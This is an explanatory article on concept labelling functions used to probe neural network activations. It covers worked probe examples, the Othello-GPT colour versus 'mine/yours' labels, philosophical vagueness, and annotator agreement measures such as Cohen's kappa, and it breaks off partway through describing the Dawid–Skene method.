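# Concept labelling functions: marking whether a human concept is present in a neural network's inputs

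## What a concept labelling function is and what a probe does with it

A concept labelling function is a rule that assigns each input of a neural network a value for some human concept. In the simplest case, the value is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Researchers need such a rule to find out whether a trained network represents the concept internally. The concept can be as simple as "a yellow belly is visible in this photograph" or as hard to define as "this text expresses ambition". The rule can be anything from a person's judgement to a few lines of code that count pawns on a chessboard.

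The network is a series of layers made up of units, and each unit combines numbers from the layer before it into one new number. The numbers the units produce for a given input are the network's activations. In a network that classifies birds, the first layer works on pixel values and the last produces a score for each species. Training determines how the units in between combine their numbers, and nobody decides in advance what any of them should represent. Anyone with access to the network can print out its activations for a photograph, but there may be thousands of them, and reading them will not show whether some combination varies with the colour of the bird's belly.

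A probe tests whether a network's activations contain information about a concept. It is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to predict the concept's label from the activations alone, without changing the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers and gives the question behind them: "Is there any information about factor ___ present in this part of the model?" To ask this about "yellow belly", researchers need photographs labelled for whether a yellow belly is present, and the labelling function supplies those labels.

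### The definition

Write X for the set of all inputs the network can take. A concept labelling function is then a map

c : X → {0, 1}

with c(x) = 1 if the concept is present in input x and c(x) = 0 if it is absent. Write f for the probed model, u for the units under examination (often one whole layer), and f_u(x) for the activations of those units on input x. The probe dataset, in the notation of de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, is the set of pairs

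(f_u(x), c(x))

for a sample of inputs x. It differs from the data on which the network learned its job, which pairs each photograph with a species.

The labeller assigns the label in each pair from the photograph, without access to the network's activations. The probe then predicts that label from the activations alone.

X is also far too large to label in full. For a network that takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, X contains every possible image of that size, and most of those look like random noise. Researchers have only the values of c on a finite sample and, if they are careful, a written definition meant to cover the rest.

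In the simplest case, c marks a concept as either present or absent. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, let c take any value from 0 to 1, so that a concept can be present to a degree. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the same interval, but for the probability that the concept is present. A value of 0.5 can therefore mean that a belly is half yellow or that there is an even chance it is yellow.

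Other concepts have several classes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. One of its example concepts maps each board to the number of targets still empty. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a study of DeepMind's chess-playing network, defines a concept as any function from the network's input to the real numbers, such as the difference in pawns between the two sides.

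Probing a language model requires one more choice, because the model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a separate list of activations for each. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes two ways to get a single list per text. One uses the activations at the last token, and the other averages the activations over all tokens. The rest of the procedure is the same as for photographs.

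### Eight photographs, start to finish

Suppose the probed model classifies bird species and the concept is "yellow belly visible". A labeller labels each of eight photographs 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. Six of the photographs will train the probe, and the other two will test it. To keep the arithmetic simple, u contains two units. All the numbers below are invented.

| Photograph | Used for | Label c(x) | Activations f_u(x) | Probe's score | Probe's output |
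| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | training | 1 | (0.9, 0.2) | 1.1 | 1 |
| 2 | training | 1 | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | training | 1 | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.6 | 1 |
| 4 | training | 0 | (0.2, 0.3) | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | training | 0 | (0.3, 0.8) | −0.7 | 0 |
| 6 | training | 0 | (0.1, 0.6) | −0.9 | 0 |
| 7 | testing | 1 | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.4 | 1 |
| 8 | testing | 0 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.3 | 1 |

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. Training is a search for weights and a constant that reproduce the labels of the six training photographs. Say the search ends at

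score = 2 × (first activation) − 1 × (second activation) − 0.5.

For photograph 1, this gives 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1, so the probe outputs 1, which matches the label. The probe's outputs for the other five photographs also match their labels.

If we plot each photograph as a point, with its two activations as coordinates, the probe is a straight line with the yellow bellies on one side and the rest on the other. The weights (2, −1) form an arrow at right angles to that line, pointing towards the yellow bellies. With thousands of units, the line becomes a hyperplane and the arrow becomes a list of thousands of weights. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, named this arrow a concept activation vector. They used it to test whether a small step along the arrow raises the network's score for a given class, for example whether moving the activations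 towards "striped" raises the score for "zebra".

The six out of six is worth very little. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), linear probes classified every training example correctly for all 148 concepts tested, because each example came with far more activations than there were examples, and in that situation a separating hyperplane is easy to find. The photographs kept out of training are the real test. On photograph 7 the probe is right. Photograph 8 shows a yellow bird whose belly is behind a leaf, so the label is 0, and the probe outputs 1. Its accuracy on new photographs is one out of two, or 50%, which is what a coin would get. (Two photographs are of course far too few. A coin gets both right a quarter of the time.)

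The probe was trained on six pairs of numbers, each labelled 1 or 0. The words "yellow belly" were not used in training, and the weights would have been the same if the column of labels had been headed "photographed in May". This is why de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues write that the dataset gives the concept's meaning "extensionally", which means by the set of things the concept applies to rather than by a definition that explains why it applies to them. For the probe, the concept is the division of the inputs into those marked 1 and those marked 0. Kim and colleagues build their method on the same idea, with the user defining "curly" by supplying pictures of curly things. They also warn that a randomly chosen set of pictures still yields a vector.

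A concept must be more than the list, because otherwise no label on the list could be wrong. Yet de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues themselves describe the attribute labels of CUB, a well-known bird dataset, as noisy, and they relabelled part of it before running their experiments. To do that, they needed some standard outside the list. In this work, "the concept" can therefore mean either the one the researchers have in mind or the one their labels pick out, and a probe has access only to the second.

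### What the accuracy is evidence of

The label of photograph 8 describes the photograph and doesn't depend on the network. Researchers use the probe's accuracy to infer something about the network, but this inference is less certain than it looks. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, collected the conclusions that researchers draw from high accuracy: that the representation is of good quality, or that the information is readable or extractable. Researchers often use these words without defining them. They take low accuracy to mean that the property is missing or unusable.

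A linear probe's accuracy is better evidence of how directly a layer's activations express a concept than of whether they contain information about it. Alain and Bengio point out that later layers cannot add information that the input lacked, so anything a layer holds about the bird's belly came from the pixels. Layers differ in how easily a simple classifier can extract that information. Alain and Bengio fitted probes along ResNet-50, a standard image network, to predict the network's own object classes, and the error on validation images fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Some of that fall may come from the probes rather than the network, because they averaged each channel down to one number, which left 256 numbers per image after the first block and 2,048 after the last.

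One remedy is to train a second probe on the raw input and compare the two. Bush and colleagues did this with a network that plays Sokoban, using concepts such as the direction in which the player will next push a box off a given square. Probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the board itself, so the activation probes were probably not computing the concepts themselves.

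A probe's failure is also ambiguous. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that separates tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The four animals can form four distinct clusters arranged so that no single hyperplane separates the striped animals (tigers and zebras) from the others. A linear probe for "stripes" would then do badly even though the network keeps striped and unstriped animals well apart.

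Even a good result on a fair test doesn't show whether or how the network uses the concept. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Concept backpropagation*, note that a successful probe doesn't guarantee that the layer uses the same information as the labelling function. A labeller judges belly colour by looking at the belly, while the activations may track the species, whose members usually have bellies of a certain colour.

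### How the labels became a separate task

Probing began in language research. Köhn's *What's in an Embedding?* (2015) evaluated word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language system, across various languages. Gupta and colleagues also studied embeddings that year. Both studies trained classifiers on embeddings to predict grammatical or semantic properties, and Belinkov counts them as perhaps the first probing studies. Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for image networks in 2016 and called the classifiers "probes".

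They needed no new labels because they probed for the classes the network was already trained to predict, which were labelled in its training data. They mentioned only in passing that other labels would work too. Kim and colleagues focused on those other labels. Their user picks a concept that need not be one of the network's classes and collects examples of it, in some experiments as few as 30 images from a search engine. In the AlphaZero study, a program did the labelling. The researchers took their concepts from the scoring functions of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and computed the concepts' values for every position in 100,000 games. Experimenters now had to choose and build the labelling function, which could introduce errors of its own.

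### The two assumptions

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research into the inner workings of neural networks, that probing needs a labelling function and that getting one can take considerable human effort for a single concept. They count the need for "carefully chosen data for well-defined concepts" as one of the method's two main challenges. The other is that probes find correlations rather than causes, so they would use probes only to suggest hypotheses. They add that researchers can find only concepts they have defined precisely enough to produce good data.

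Every probing result that someone reads as a finding about a human concept therefore leans on two assumptions.

The assumption of reliable labels is that, for each input in the probe dataset, the recorded label equals c(x), the value that the stated definition requires. A single wrong label, such as a 0 for a photograph that plainly shows a yellow belly, makes this assumption false, so it probably fails for most large datasets. In practice, what matters is how many labels are wrong and whether the errors follow a pattern. Wrong labels can make a probe look better. Suppose the labeller of photograph 8 recognises the species, knows that it has a yellow belly, and writes 1 although the belly is hidden behind the leaf. This mistake raises the probe's accuracy from 50% to 100%, although neither the network nor the probe has changed.

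Calling a concept well defined assumes that its definition fixes exactly one value of c(x) for every input to which the researchers apply it. A single borderline case makes this assumption false. For example, the definition may not say how to label a bird with a cream-coloured belly, or one with a sliver of yellow showing under the wing. Neither label for such a photograph is an error, because there is no correct value for it to match. Labels can therefore be reliable only if the concept is well defined. This also makes disagreement between two labellers hard to interpret, because one of them may have been careless or the definition may not cover the case. Agreement doesn't show that the definition covers it, since two people can share a habit of calling cream yellow. Even when the concept is well defined and the labels are reliable, the labels can fit some other concept equally well.

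Borderline cases are a minor problem for a concept like "yellow belly visible", but they might make up most of the data for "ambition". If a character in a story applies for a promotion because her rent has gone up, it is unclear whether that counts as ambition, but someone still has to label it 1 or 0.

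## Writing the rule for present and absent

A labeller can't label every bird photograph from the words "yellow belly" alone. One photograph might show two birds, another a bird from behind, and a third a china canary. If the researchers don't decide such cases in advance, the labeller will decide them one at a time, and may handle similar cases differently at different times.

### What the rule has to settle

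The researchers must choose a unit, the thing that receives the label. Suppose a photograph shows a yellow-bellied bird beside a white-bellied one. If the unit is the whole image, the label is 1 because the image contains a yellow belly. If the unit is a region of the image, the region with the yellow belly gets a 1 and the region with the white belly gets a 0. The choice also determines which activations go with which label. In their Sokoban study, Bush and colleagues labelled each square of the board separately, because what happens to a square depends mostly on its neighbours and because the network's layers preserve the layout of the board. Probes that used only the activations at a square's own position did almost as well as those using a three-by-three patch around it, so the square was probably a good unit for this network.

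Labelled units of text range from whole documents to single tokens. With small units, a label can depend on words that had no influence on the activations it is paired with. For example, a labeller who has read all of "She applied for the promotion because her rent had gone up" may decide that "promotion" has nothing to do with ambition here. But a language model that processes text from left to right produces its activations at "promotion" before it gets to "rent".

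The rule also needs a domain, the set of inputs to which it applies. A photograph of an empty branch contains no yellow belly, so 0 is a correct label for it. But if most of the 0s are empty branches, a probe can score well by detecting birds. Researchers can restrict the rule to photographs of a single living bird and leave the branch and the china canary unlabelled. Their result then applies only to such photographs.

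A harder decision is whether the label describes the picture or the bird. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, separate the two formally, writing W for the world, X for the network's inputs, and α for whatever turns W into X, such as a camera. In their scheme, what the network might represent is a function of W, whereas the labelling function c : X → {0, 1} is a function of X. The difference matters when two birds produce the same picture, as two distant silhouettes could even if only one of the birds has a yellow belly. A rule about the birds would then require c to give the same input two different labels, so no such function exists.

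Texts raise a similar question about what is explicit and what is implied. "A male American goldfinch in June" doesn't mention a belly, but a birdwatcher knows it is yellow. The researchers have to decide whether an implied belly counts and, if so, how much the imagined reader knows about birds. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's own example, a network trained on Amazon reviews in which one unit tracks sentiment, shows how easily the two questions can be confused. They list the writer's sentiment as the modelled quantity and human labelling as the function that assigns it. But the labeller has only the review, and a sarcastic or dutifully polite review can express a sentiment its writer didn't feel.

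### Three rules, five photographs

Here are three possible rules for labelling "yellow belly" in photographs of birds. Under the species rule, the label is 1 if the bird belongs to a species whose adults have yellow bellies. Under the visibility rule, it is 1 if any yellow on the belly is visible in the image. Under the majority rule, it is 1 if most of the belly is yellow. The photographs in this example are invented.

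| Photograph | Species rule | Visibility rule | Majority rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult of a yellow-bellied species, facing the camera | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adult of the same species, belly behind a leaf | 1 | 0 | – |
| Young bird of the same species, belly still grey | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird of a white-bellied species with a small yellow patch low on the belly | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bird of a white-bellied species, belly covered in yellow pollen | 0 | 1 | 1 |

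The three rules agree only on the first photograph. The dash marks a case where the wording is unclear about whether the labeller may rely on knowing the species, which would make most of the hidden belly surely yellow, or must go by what the picture shows. The pollen raises a similar problem, which isn't visible in the table. Someone who takes a bird's colour to be the colour of its feathers would change both 1s in the last row to 0.

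None of the rules is wrong, but they lead to different experiments. The species rule takes the least work, since one decision per species labels every photograph. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar rule, giving all photographs of a species the attribute label that most of them had. The species rule has a serious weakness when the network classifies species, because a lookup table applied to the network's own answer would reproduce the labels. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a represented quantity "emergent" only if no simple function recovers it from the output, so a yellow belly labelled by the species rule doesn't qualify. A probe near the last layer could score highly even if the network had discarded all information about the belly in the picture.

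### Black or white, mine or yours

A rule can label every case unambiguously and still lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. The best-known example comes from the board game Othello.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received lists of moves such as "A4", without any picture of the board, and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

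To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues labelled every square black, white or empty, which a program can do by replaying the moves. Linear probes mislabelled at least 20% of the squares at every layer, compared with 27 to 29% for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, reduced the error to as little as 1.7%. The researchers concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation had no simple linear form.

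*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studies the same network but labels each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by colour. Linear probes reached at most 75% accuracy with the colour labels, but between 91% and 99.6% with the relative ones. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports similar accuracies for a separately trained network, about 75% with colour labels and 91% to 99.5% with relative labels.

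Both sets of labels are correct, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other. A linear probe can't make this translation, even if the activations contain one number that is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another that is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is.

| To move | Disc is | Numbers | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | mine | (+1, +1) | black |
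| Black | yours | (−1, +1) | white |
| White | mine | (+1, −1) | white |
| White | yours | (−1, −1) | black |

A disc is black when the two numbers have the same sign. If the discs are plotted as points, the black ones are at two opposite corners of a square and the white ones are at the other two. A nonlinear probe can separate the two groups but a linear probe can't, as with Crabbé and van der Schaar's striped animals.

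This simplified picture predicts quite well the disappointing 75% score that Nanda and colleagues and Hazineh and colleagues measured. Li and colleagues report that about 47% of squares are empty on average. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on 47% plus half of the remaining 53%, or about 73.5% of squares.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on a summary of the moves that recorded who had placed each disc and when, but ignored all flips. Without using the network, these classifiers reached 80% on the colour labels, while a linear probe on the network's activations reached 74%. On the relative labels, classifiers using the same kind of summary reached 81% and the linear probe 99%. By this measure, the linear probe's result on relative labels shows clearly that the network works out the flips, while its result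 on colour labels is no evidence either way.

The network has to predict a move for black at one step and for white at the next. Hazineh and colleagues point out that the rules for a legal move refer only to a player's own discs and the opponent's, so with relative labels a single procedure works for both players. These labels can look odd to someone watching a game, because every disc that doesn't flip changes between "mine" and "yours" at each turn.

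### Reading a failed probe

Li and colleagues were right that colour has no simple linear form in that network, and Nanda and colleagues say that they don't contradict this result. A failed probe is evidence only about the concept as the labelling rule defines it, in the rule's frame of reference. It would be a mistake to conclude from a failed linear probe for colour that the network has no simple representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues call the danger "projecting our preconceptions", and admit that the relative frame seemed obvious only afterwards.

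Before reporting that a network lacks a concept, researchers can try writing the rule in another frame of reference. When a bird faces the camera, its left wing appears on the right of the picture, so "the bird's left wing is raised" and "the wing on the left of the picture is raised" can label the same photograph differently. The choice of scale can also matter. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a unit whose activation is the square of the distance between two bodies. The unit looks nonlinear if the label is "distance", but it is exactly linear if the label is "distance squared", the quantity used in Newton's law.

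A researcher who tries twenty frames may find one that works by luck, so a rule chosen for its high score needs support from something other than that score. In the Othello case, Nanda and colleagues found that support by intervening on the network. They added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, as if a disc had flipped, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The average number of wrong moves per position fell from 2.7 without the intervention to 0.10 with it.

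In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks with linear probes that sorted each square into 13 classes (six kinds of piece for each side, plus empty). In most of the networks, the board that the probe recovered had no causal role in predicting the next move.

Later Othello studies, such as *MetaOthello* (2026), use the relative labels as standard. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and takes the result as a sign that the network represents the board in a form people can understand, because that form matches a human player's point of view. That may be so, but people who knew the game well had started with colour labels, so the match was easy to see only in hindsight.

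### Words without sharp edges

In Othello, every square has exactly one right label, but most concepts that people want to probe for don't have one right label in every case. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied why.

The oldest problem is the sorites paradox, traditionally credited to Eubulides of Miletus in the fourth century BC. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems that no amount of sand is a heap. The same argument applies to a photograph of a bird with a lemon-yellow belly, edited in a thousand steps, each too small to see, until the belly is white. The first picture shows a yellow belly, and if one picture does, it seems the next must too, because it looks the same. Applying that principle a thousand times leads to the conclusion that the white belly in the last picture is yellow.

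A labelling function with values 0 and 1 has to break the principle somewhere. If c is 1 for the first picture and 0 for the last, it must switch between two neighbouring pictures that look the same to the eye. The ordinary meaning of "yellow" doesn't determine which two.

Philosophers disagree about what this shows. Timothy Williamson argues in *Vagueness* (1994) that the boundary exists but we can't know where it is. A cream-coloured belly would then have a correct label that no labeller could discover, so this view gives labellers little practical help. Kit Fine, in "Vagueness, Truth and Logic" (1975), considers all the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise. He counts a sentence as true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and neither otherwise. A third approach, which builds on Lotfi Zadeh's "Fuzzy Sets" (1965), lets things belong to a category to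 a degree. Each of these views resembles a way of labelling described below.

"Yellow" is vague along a few measurable dimensions, such as hue. Other words are harder to define because the things they describe may share no single feature. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein finds no feature common to all games, only overlapping similarities like those among members of a family. Many games have winners and losers, but a child's game of throwing a ball at a wall doesn't. Ring-a-ring-o'-roses takes no skill, unlike chess. "Ambition" seems to cover a similar mix. Wanting a promotion, practising the violin six hours a day and plotting against a rival are related, but it is hard to write a condition that all of them meet and that mere greed or diligence doesn't.

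Eleanor Rosch tested such observations in experiments in the 1970s. She asked students to rate how good an example of a category various things were. They rated robins as good examples of "bird" and penguins as poor ones, and chairs as good examples of "furniture" and telephones as poor ones. For "Family Resemblances" (1975), she and Carolyn Mervis asked people to list the attributes of each member of a category. Few attributes, if any, applied to every member, and people rated members as more typical when they shared more attributes with the others. People seem to judge other cases partly by how much they resemble the most typical ones, called prototypes.

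William Labov studied the boundary of one category in "The Boundaries of Words and Their Meanings" (1973). He drew cup-like vessels with handles. In one series, the depth stayed the same while the width grew from about equal to the depth to two and a half times the depth. He showed people the drawings one at a time and asked them to name each one. Then he asked them to imagine the same vessels with coffee in them, filled with mashed potatoes on a dinner table, or holding cut flowers on a shelf.

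Nearly everyone called the narrowest vessel a cup. As the vessels got wider, more people called them bowls, but there was no width at which everybody switched. The setting also affected which word people chose. They switched to "bowl" at a smaller width when the vessel held mashed potatoes than when no setting was mentioned.

The gradual changeover is an empirical example of the sorites problem. The effect of the potatoes is a more serious problem for anyone writing a labelling function, because c(x) is supposed to depend on x alone, and here the name changed while the drawing stayed the same. A rule for "cup" therefore has to fix the setting as well as the shape. Similarly, labellers may well call a bird's buff belly yellow after seeing fifty white ones, but may not after seeing fifty canaries.

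### What it would take for a network to have the concept

If people can't say exactly where a concept ends, it is unclear what it means for a network to have learned it. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) addresses this question with an undemanding standard, on which having a concept is a matter of abilities and requires neither consciousness nor mental states. Following Gottlob Frege, he separates a concept's extension from its meaning. Activation patterns that occur with the right instances show that a network has the extension. Having the meaning also involves representing some of the concept's inferential relations, for instance that a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs.

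A probe's accuracy is evidence only about the labelled part of the concept's extension. Räz thinks that networks learn some relations between concepts. He cites a study by Bau and colleagues, who found that a network trained to classify scenes had developed a detector for aeroplanes, useful for recognising both "airfield" and "hangar". But he doubts that existing methods can establish which concept such a detector stands for. They all require a person to specify or recognise the concept from a limited set of instances, and a limited set is compatible with many meanings. For example, he writes that where we see a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

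As partial remedies, he suggests checking whether methods with different weaknesses find the same concept, and testing methods on synthetic data labelled with intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures. Neither solves the problem, because the first is limited by the quality of the methods compared and the second needs a principled way of writing the labels.

Räz also discusses research by Zaslavsky and colleagues on colour words. Languages divide the same palette differently, and in the four that Räz compares, when the number of colour words changes, the whole division changes too. So the range of colours called "yellow" depends partly on which other colour words are available. Labellers choosing among "yellow", "cream" and "buff" will probably mark fewer bellies yellow than those choosing only between "yellow" and "not yellow".

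The assumption that a concept is well defined can hold for a written rule with a stated domain, but hardly for the English word "yellow", let alone "ambition". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge this problem in their own theory. They would like to limit it to concepts that people can understand, but they call that family "somewhat vague" and note that terms such as "is grammatical" are hard to define formally. In practice, they say, human labellers can stand in for the missing definition. This produces labels, but it leaves the borderline cases to the labellers' habits.

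### Dealing with the borderline cases

Researchers can stipulate a sharp boundary, for example by counting a belly as yellow if more than half of its visible area has a hue between two stated values. The concept is then well defined for every photograph in which someone can measure the belly. Wittgenstein held that we can draw such a boundary for a special purpose, although the word was usable without one. However, two photographs that look alike can get opposite labels, and readers who see "yellow belly" in the results will think of the ordinary concept and not of the 50% threshold. Following Fine's approach, the researchers can check their conclusion by moving the threshold to 40% and to 60%, relabelling the photographs and training new probes each time. If the conclusion holds only at 50%, it depends on the choice of threshold.

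Dropping the borderline cases is easier and makes the labels more reliable, but it raises scores partly by removing the harder cases from the test. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 test photographs are clear cases and 200 are borderline, and that a probe agrees with a stipulated rule on 95% of the clear cases and 60% of the borderline ones. Its accuracy is 95% on the clear cases alone and 88% on all 1,000 photographs. If half of the inputs are borderline, as they might be for "ambition", the same probe on the same network gets 77.5%. The 95% is a fair result for clear cases, but anyone who uses the probe on ordinary inputs will encounter borderline cases too.

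If the training data leave out borderline cases, they also don't determine where the probe's cut-off should be. Suppose every clear yellow belly scores above 3 along some direction and every clear white belly scores below −3. Any cut-off between −3 and 3 then separates them perfectly. The probe will still output 1 or 0 for a cream belly, but where it switches between them depends on details of the training procedure that have nothing to do with colour.

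Graded labels, such as the share of the belly that is yellow, avoid a sharp cutoff between present and absent. They work well where the scale exists independently of the labeller, as with the difference in pawns in the AlphaZero study. "Ambition" has no such scale, so a label of 0.6 can be mistaken for a measurement. Typicality ratings like Rosch's may not measure the degree to which a concept is present, which limits their use as a substitute. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman found in "What Some Concepts Might Not Be" (1983) that people rate 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, although every whole number is either odd or not. People will give graded answers even about a concept that has no degrees, and a probe trained on such ratings could detect familiarity instead of the concept.

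A third label, "undecided", shows which cases the rule doesn't cover, but it replaces one blurred boundary with two, since someone now has to decide where "yellow" ends and "undecided" begins. It also tends to group unrelated cases. A cream belly, a belly behind a leaf and a picture too dark to make out have little in common, so there is probably no single feature for a probe to detect if it is trained to recognise "undecided" as its own class. The label is more useful in the test set. Researchers can train the probe on the clear cases, then test it on the undecided ones and report those scores separately. If the probe detects yellowness, the cream bellies should score between the yellow and the white ones. If they all score clearly as yellow or all clearly as white, the probe may be detecting something else, or the network may separate yellow from white at a different point.

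The remaining option is to split the concept. "Yellow belly" becomes "the belly is visible" and "more than half of the visible belly is yellow". The photograph with the leaf then has a clear answer to the first, and the second doesn't apply to it. Splitting is a natural response to family resemblance, where no single feature is common to every case. For "ambition", the parts might be "the character wants a higher position", "the character makes a plan to get it" and "the character gives something up for it". Each part needs its own labels and its own probe, which adds work, and with many probes one may succeed by chance. The parts can also be vague themselves. Finding that a network represents all three would not establish that anything in it corresponds to ambition.

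## Labels given by human annotators

For concepts such as "yellow belly" or "ambition", a group of people called annotators often applies the labelling rule to hundreds or thousands of inputs. Annotators may be experts, such as radiologists, or crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. They get tired, misread instructions and disagree about what counts as yellow, so careful projects compare several annotators' labels for the same inputs.

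### From guidelines to final labels

Annotation starts with written guidelines that state the rule and give a few clear examples of each label. They also give borderline examples, which are more useful, with the reason for each decision (a cream belly is labelled 0, and pollen on the feathers doesn't count).

In a pilot round, two or more annotators apply the guidelines to a small sample, say 100 photographs, without seeing each other's labels. If they could confer, their agreement wouldn't show that the guidelines are clear. The researchers measure the agreement and then look at every photograph the annotators labelled differently. The guidelines need revising if both annotators can use them to defend their answers, but not if one annotator overlooked a patch of yellow. The next round needs new photographs, because the annotators have already discussed the old ones.

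In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) describe a cycle like this as the usual practice in language research. Once agreement is high enough, a single annotator labels each input in the final dataset. They object that researchers rarely check whether the sample used to measure agreement resembles the rest of the data. A pilot of birds in profile, for instance, gives little idea of how people will label birds seen from behind. Having at least two people label everything costs more, but it shows where they disagree throughout the dataset.

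When annotators disagree, someone has to decide the label. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used a collection of knee X-rays in which two radiologists graded the severity of osteoarthritis. A third stepped in if the two disagreed about whether the grade was above the usual threshold for the disease, or about whether the knee had got better or worse since an earlier X-ray. If the third reading matched one of the first two, it became final. Otherwise, all three met to agree on a grade. For smaller differences, the more senior radiologist's grade stood.

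Most of the ten concepts that Koh and colleagues used got less attention than the severity grade. Two readers assessed the two concepts about narrowing of the joint space, but a single radiologist assessed the other eight, which include bone spurs at various places in the knee. For patients who never reached the threshold for osteoarthritis, nobody assessed those eight, and the researchers entered them as absent. A 0 for "bone spur" can therefore mean either that a radiologist found none or that nobody checked.

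### Measuring agreement

Suppose two annotators, A and B, mark whether a yellow belly is present in each of 100 photographs. They agree that it is present in 5 and absent in 85. Of the remaining 10, A marks only 5 as present, and B marks only the other 5.

| | B: present | B: absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: present | 5 | 5 |
| A: absent | 5 | 85 |

Annotators A and B agree on 90 of the 100 photographs, so their raw agreement is 0.90. An annotator who wrote 0 every time without looking at the photographs would also agree with B on 90 of them. When a concept is rare, most of the agreement comes from inputs that plainly lack it. At least one of A and B marked the concept as present in 15 photographs, but both did so in only 5.

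Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for the agreement to be expected by chance. Write A for the observed agreement and C for the chance agreement. Then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

To find C, imagine that both annotators hand out their labels at random but keep their overall proportions. Each marks 10% of the photographs as present, so both would mark the same one as present with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would mark it as absent with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This gives C = 0.82 and

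κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotator who always writes 0 gets a kappa of 0 with B. If the concept had been common, with 45 photographs that both annotators marked as present and 45 that both marked as absent, the same raw agreement of 0.90 would have given a kappa of 0.80.

How high kappa should be is a matter of long dispute, and Passonneau and Carpenter think that a high value is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. They point out that accurate annotators can get a low kappa when a concept is rare. Take two annotators who are each right 90% of the time, whatever the correct label, and who make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of inputs (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). If half of the inputs have the concept, their kappa is 0.64, but if only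 5% have it, kappa drops to about 0.25. (Passonneau and Carpenter get a figure just below zero for a similar case. They calculate chance agreement from the true share of inputs with the concept, 5%, although the formula calls for the share that each annotator marks as present, here 14%. They also use the annotators' accuracy in place of their agreement.)

For a probe dataset, though, the low kappa reflects a real problem. If 50 out of 1,000 inputs have the concept, each of these annotators would correctly mark it as present in 45 inputs and wrongly mark it as present in another 95. About two thirds of the positive examples would be wrong, even though the annotator is 90% accurate.

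Their other point, that a high kappa doesn't guarantee good labels, is harder to answer. Two annotators who always give the wrong label agree perfectly. More realistically, people make the same mistake on difficult inputs. In a project one of the two authors worked on, annotators labelling names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. Kappa is also imprecise when the sample is small. With 100 photographs, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.77 for the kappa of 0.44.

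### Turning several labels into one

A probe normally needs one label per input. The simplest way to get it is a majority vote, which gives each input the label that most of its annotators chose. This works well if the annotators are about equally good and their mistakes are independent. If each is right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right 90% of the time and the majority of five 94%. If one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others only 60%, the majority is right about 82% of the time, so the researchers would do better to use only the first annotator's labels.

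Researchers who combine labels from several annotators could give more weight to the more accurate ones, but measuring accuracy directly requires the true labels, which the researchers are trying to establish. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem while working on patient records. Their method estimates the true labels and the annotators' error rates together. In the simplest case, each annotator has two rates: how often they mark the concept as present when it is present, and how often they do so when it is absent.

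1. Give every input a provisional probability that the concept is present, such as the share of its annotators who marked it as present.
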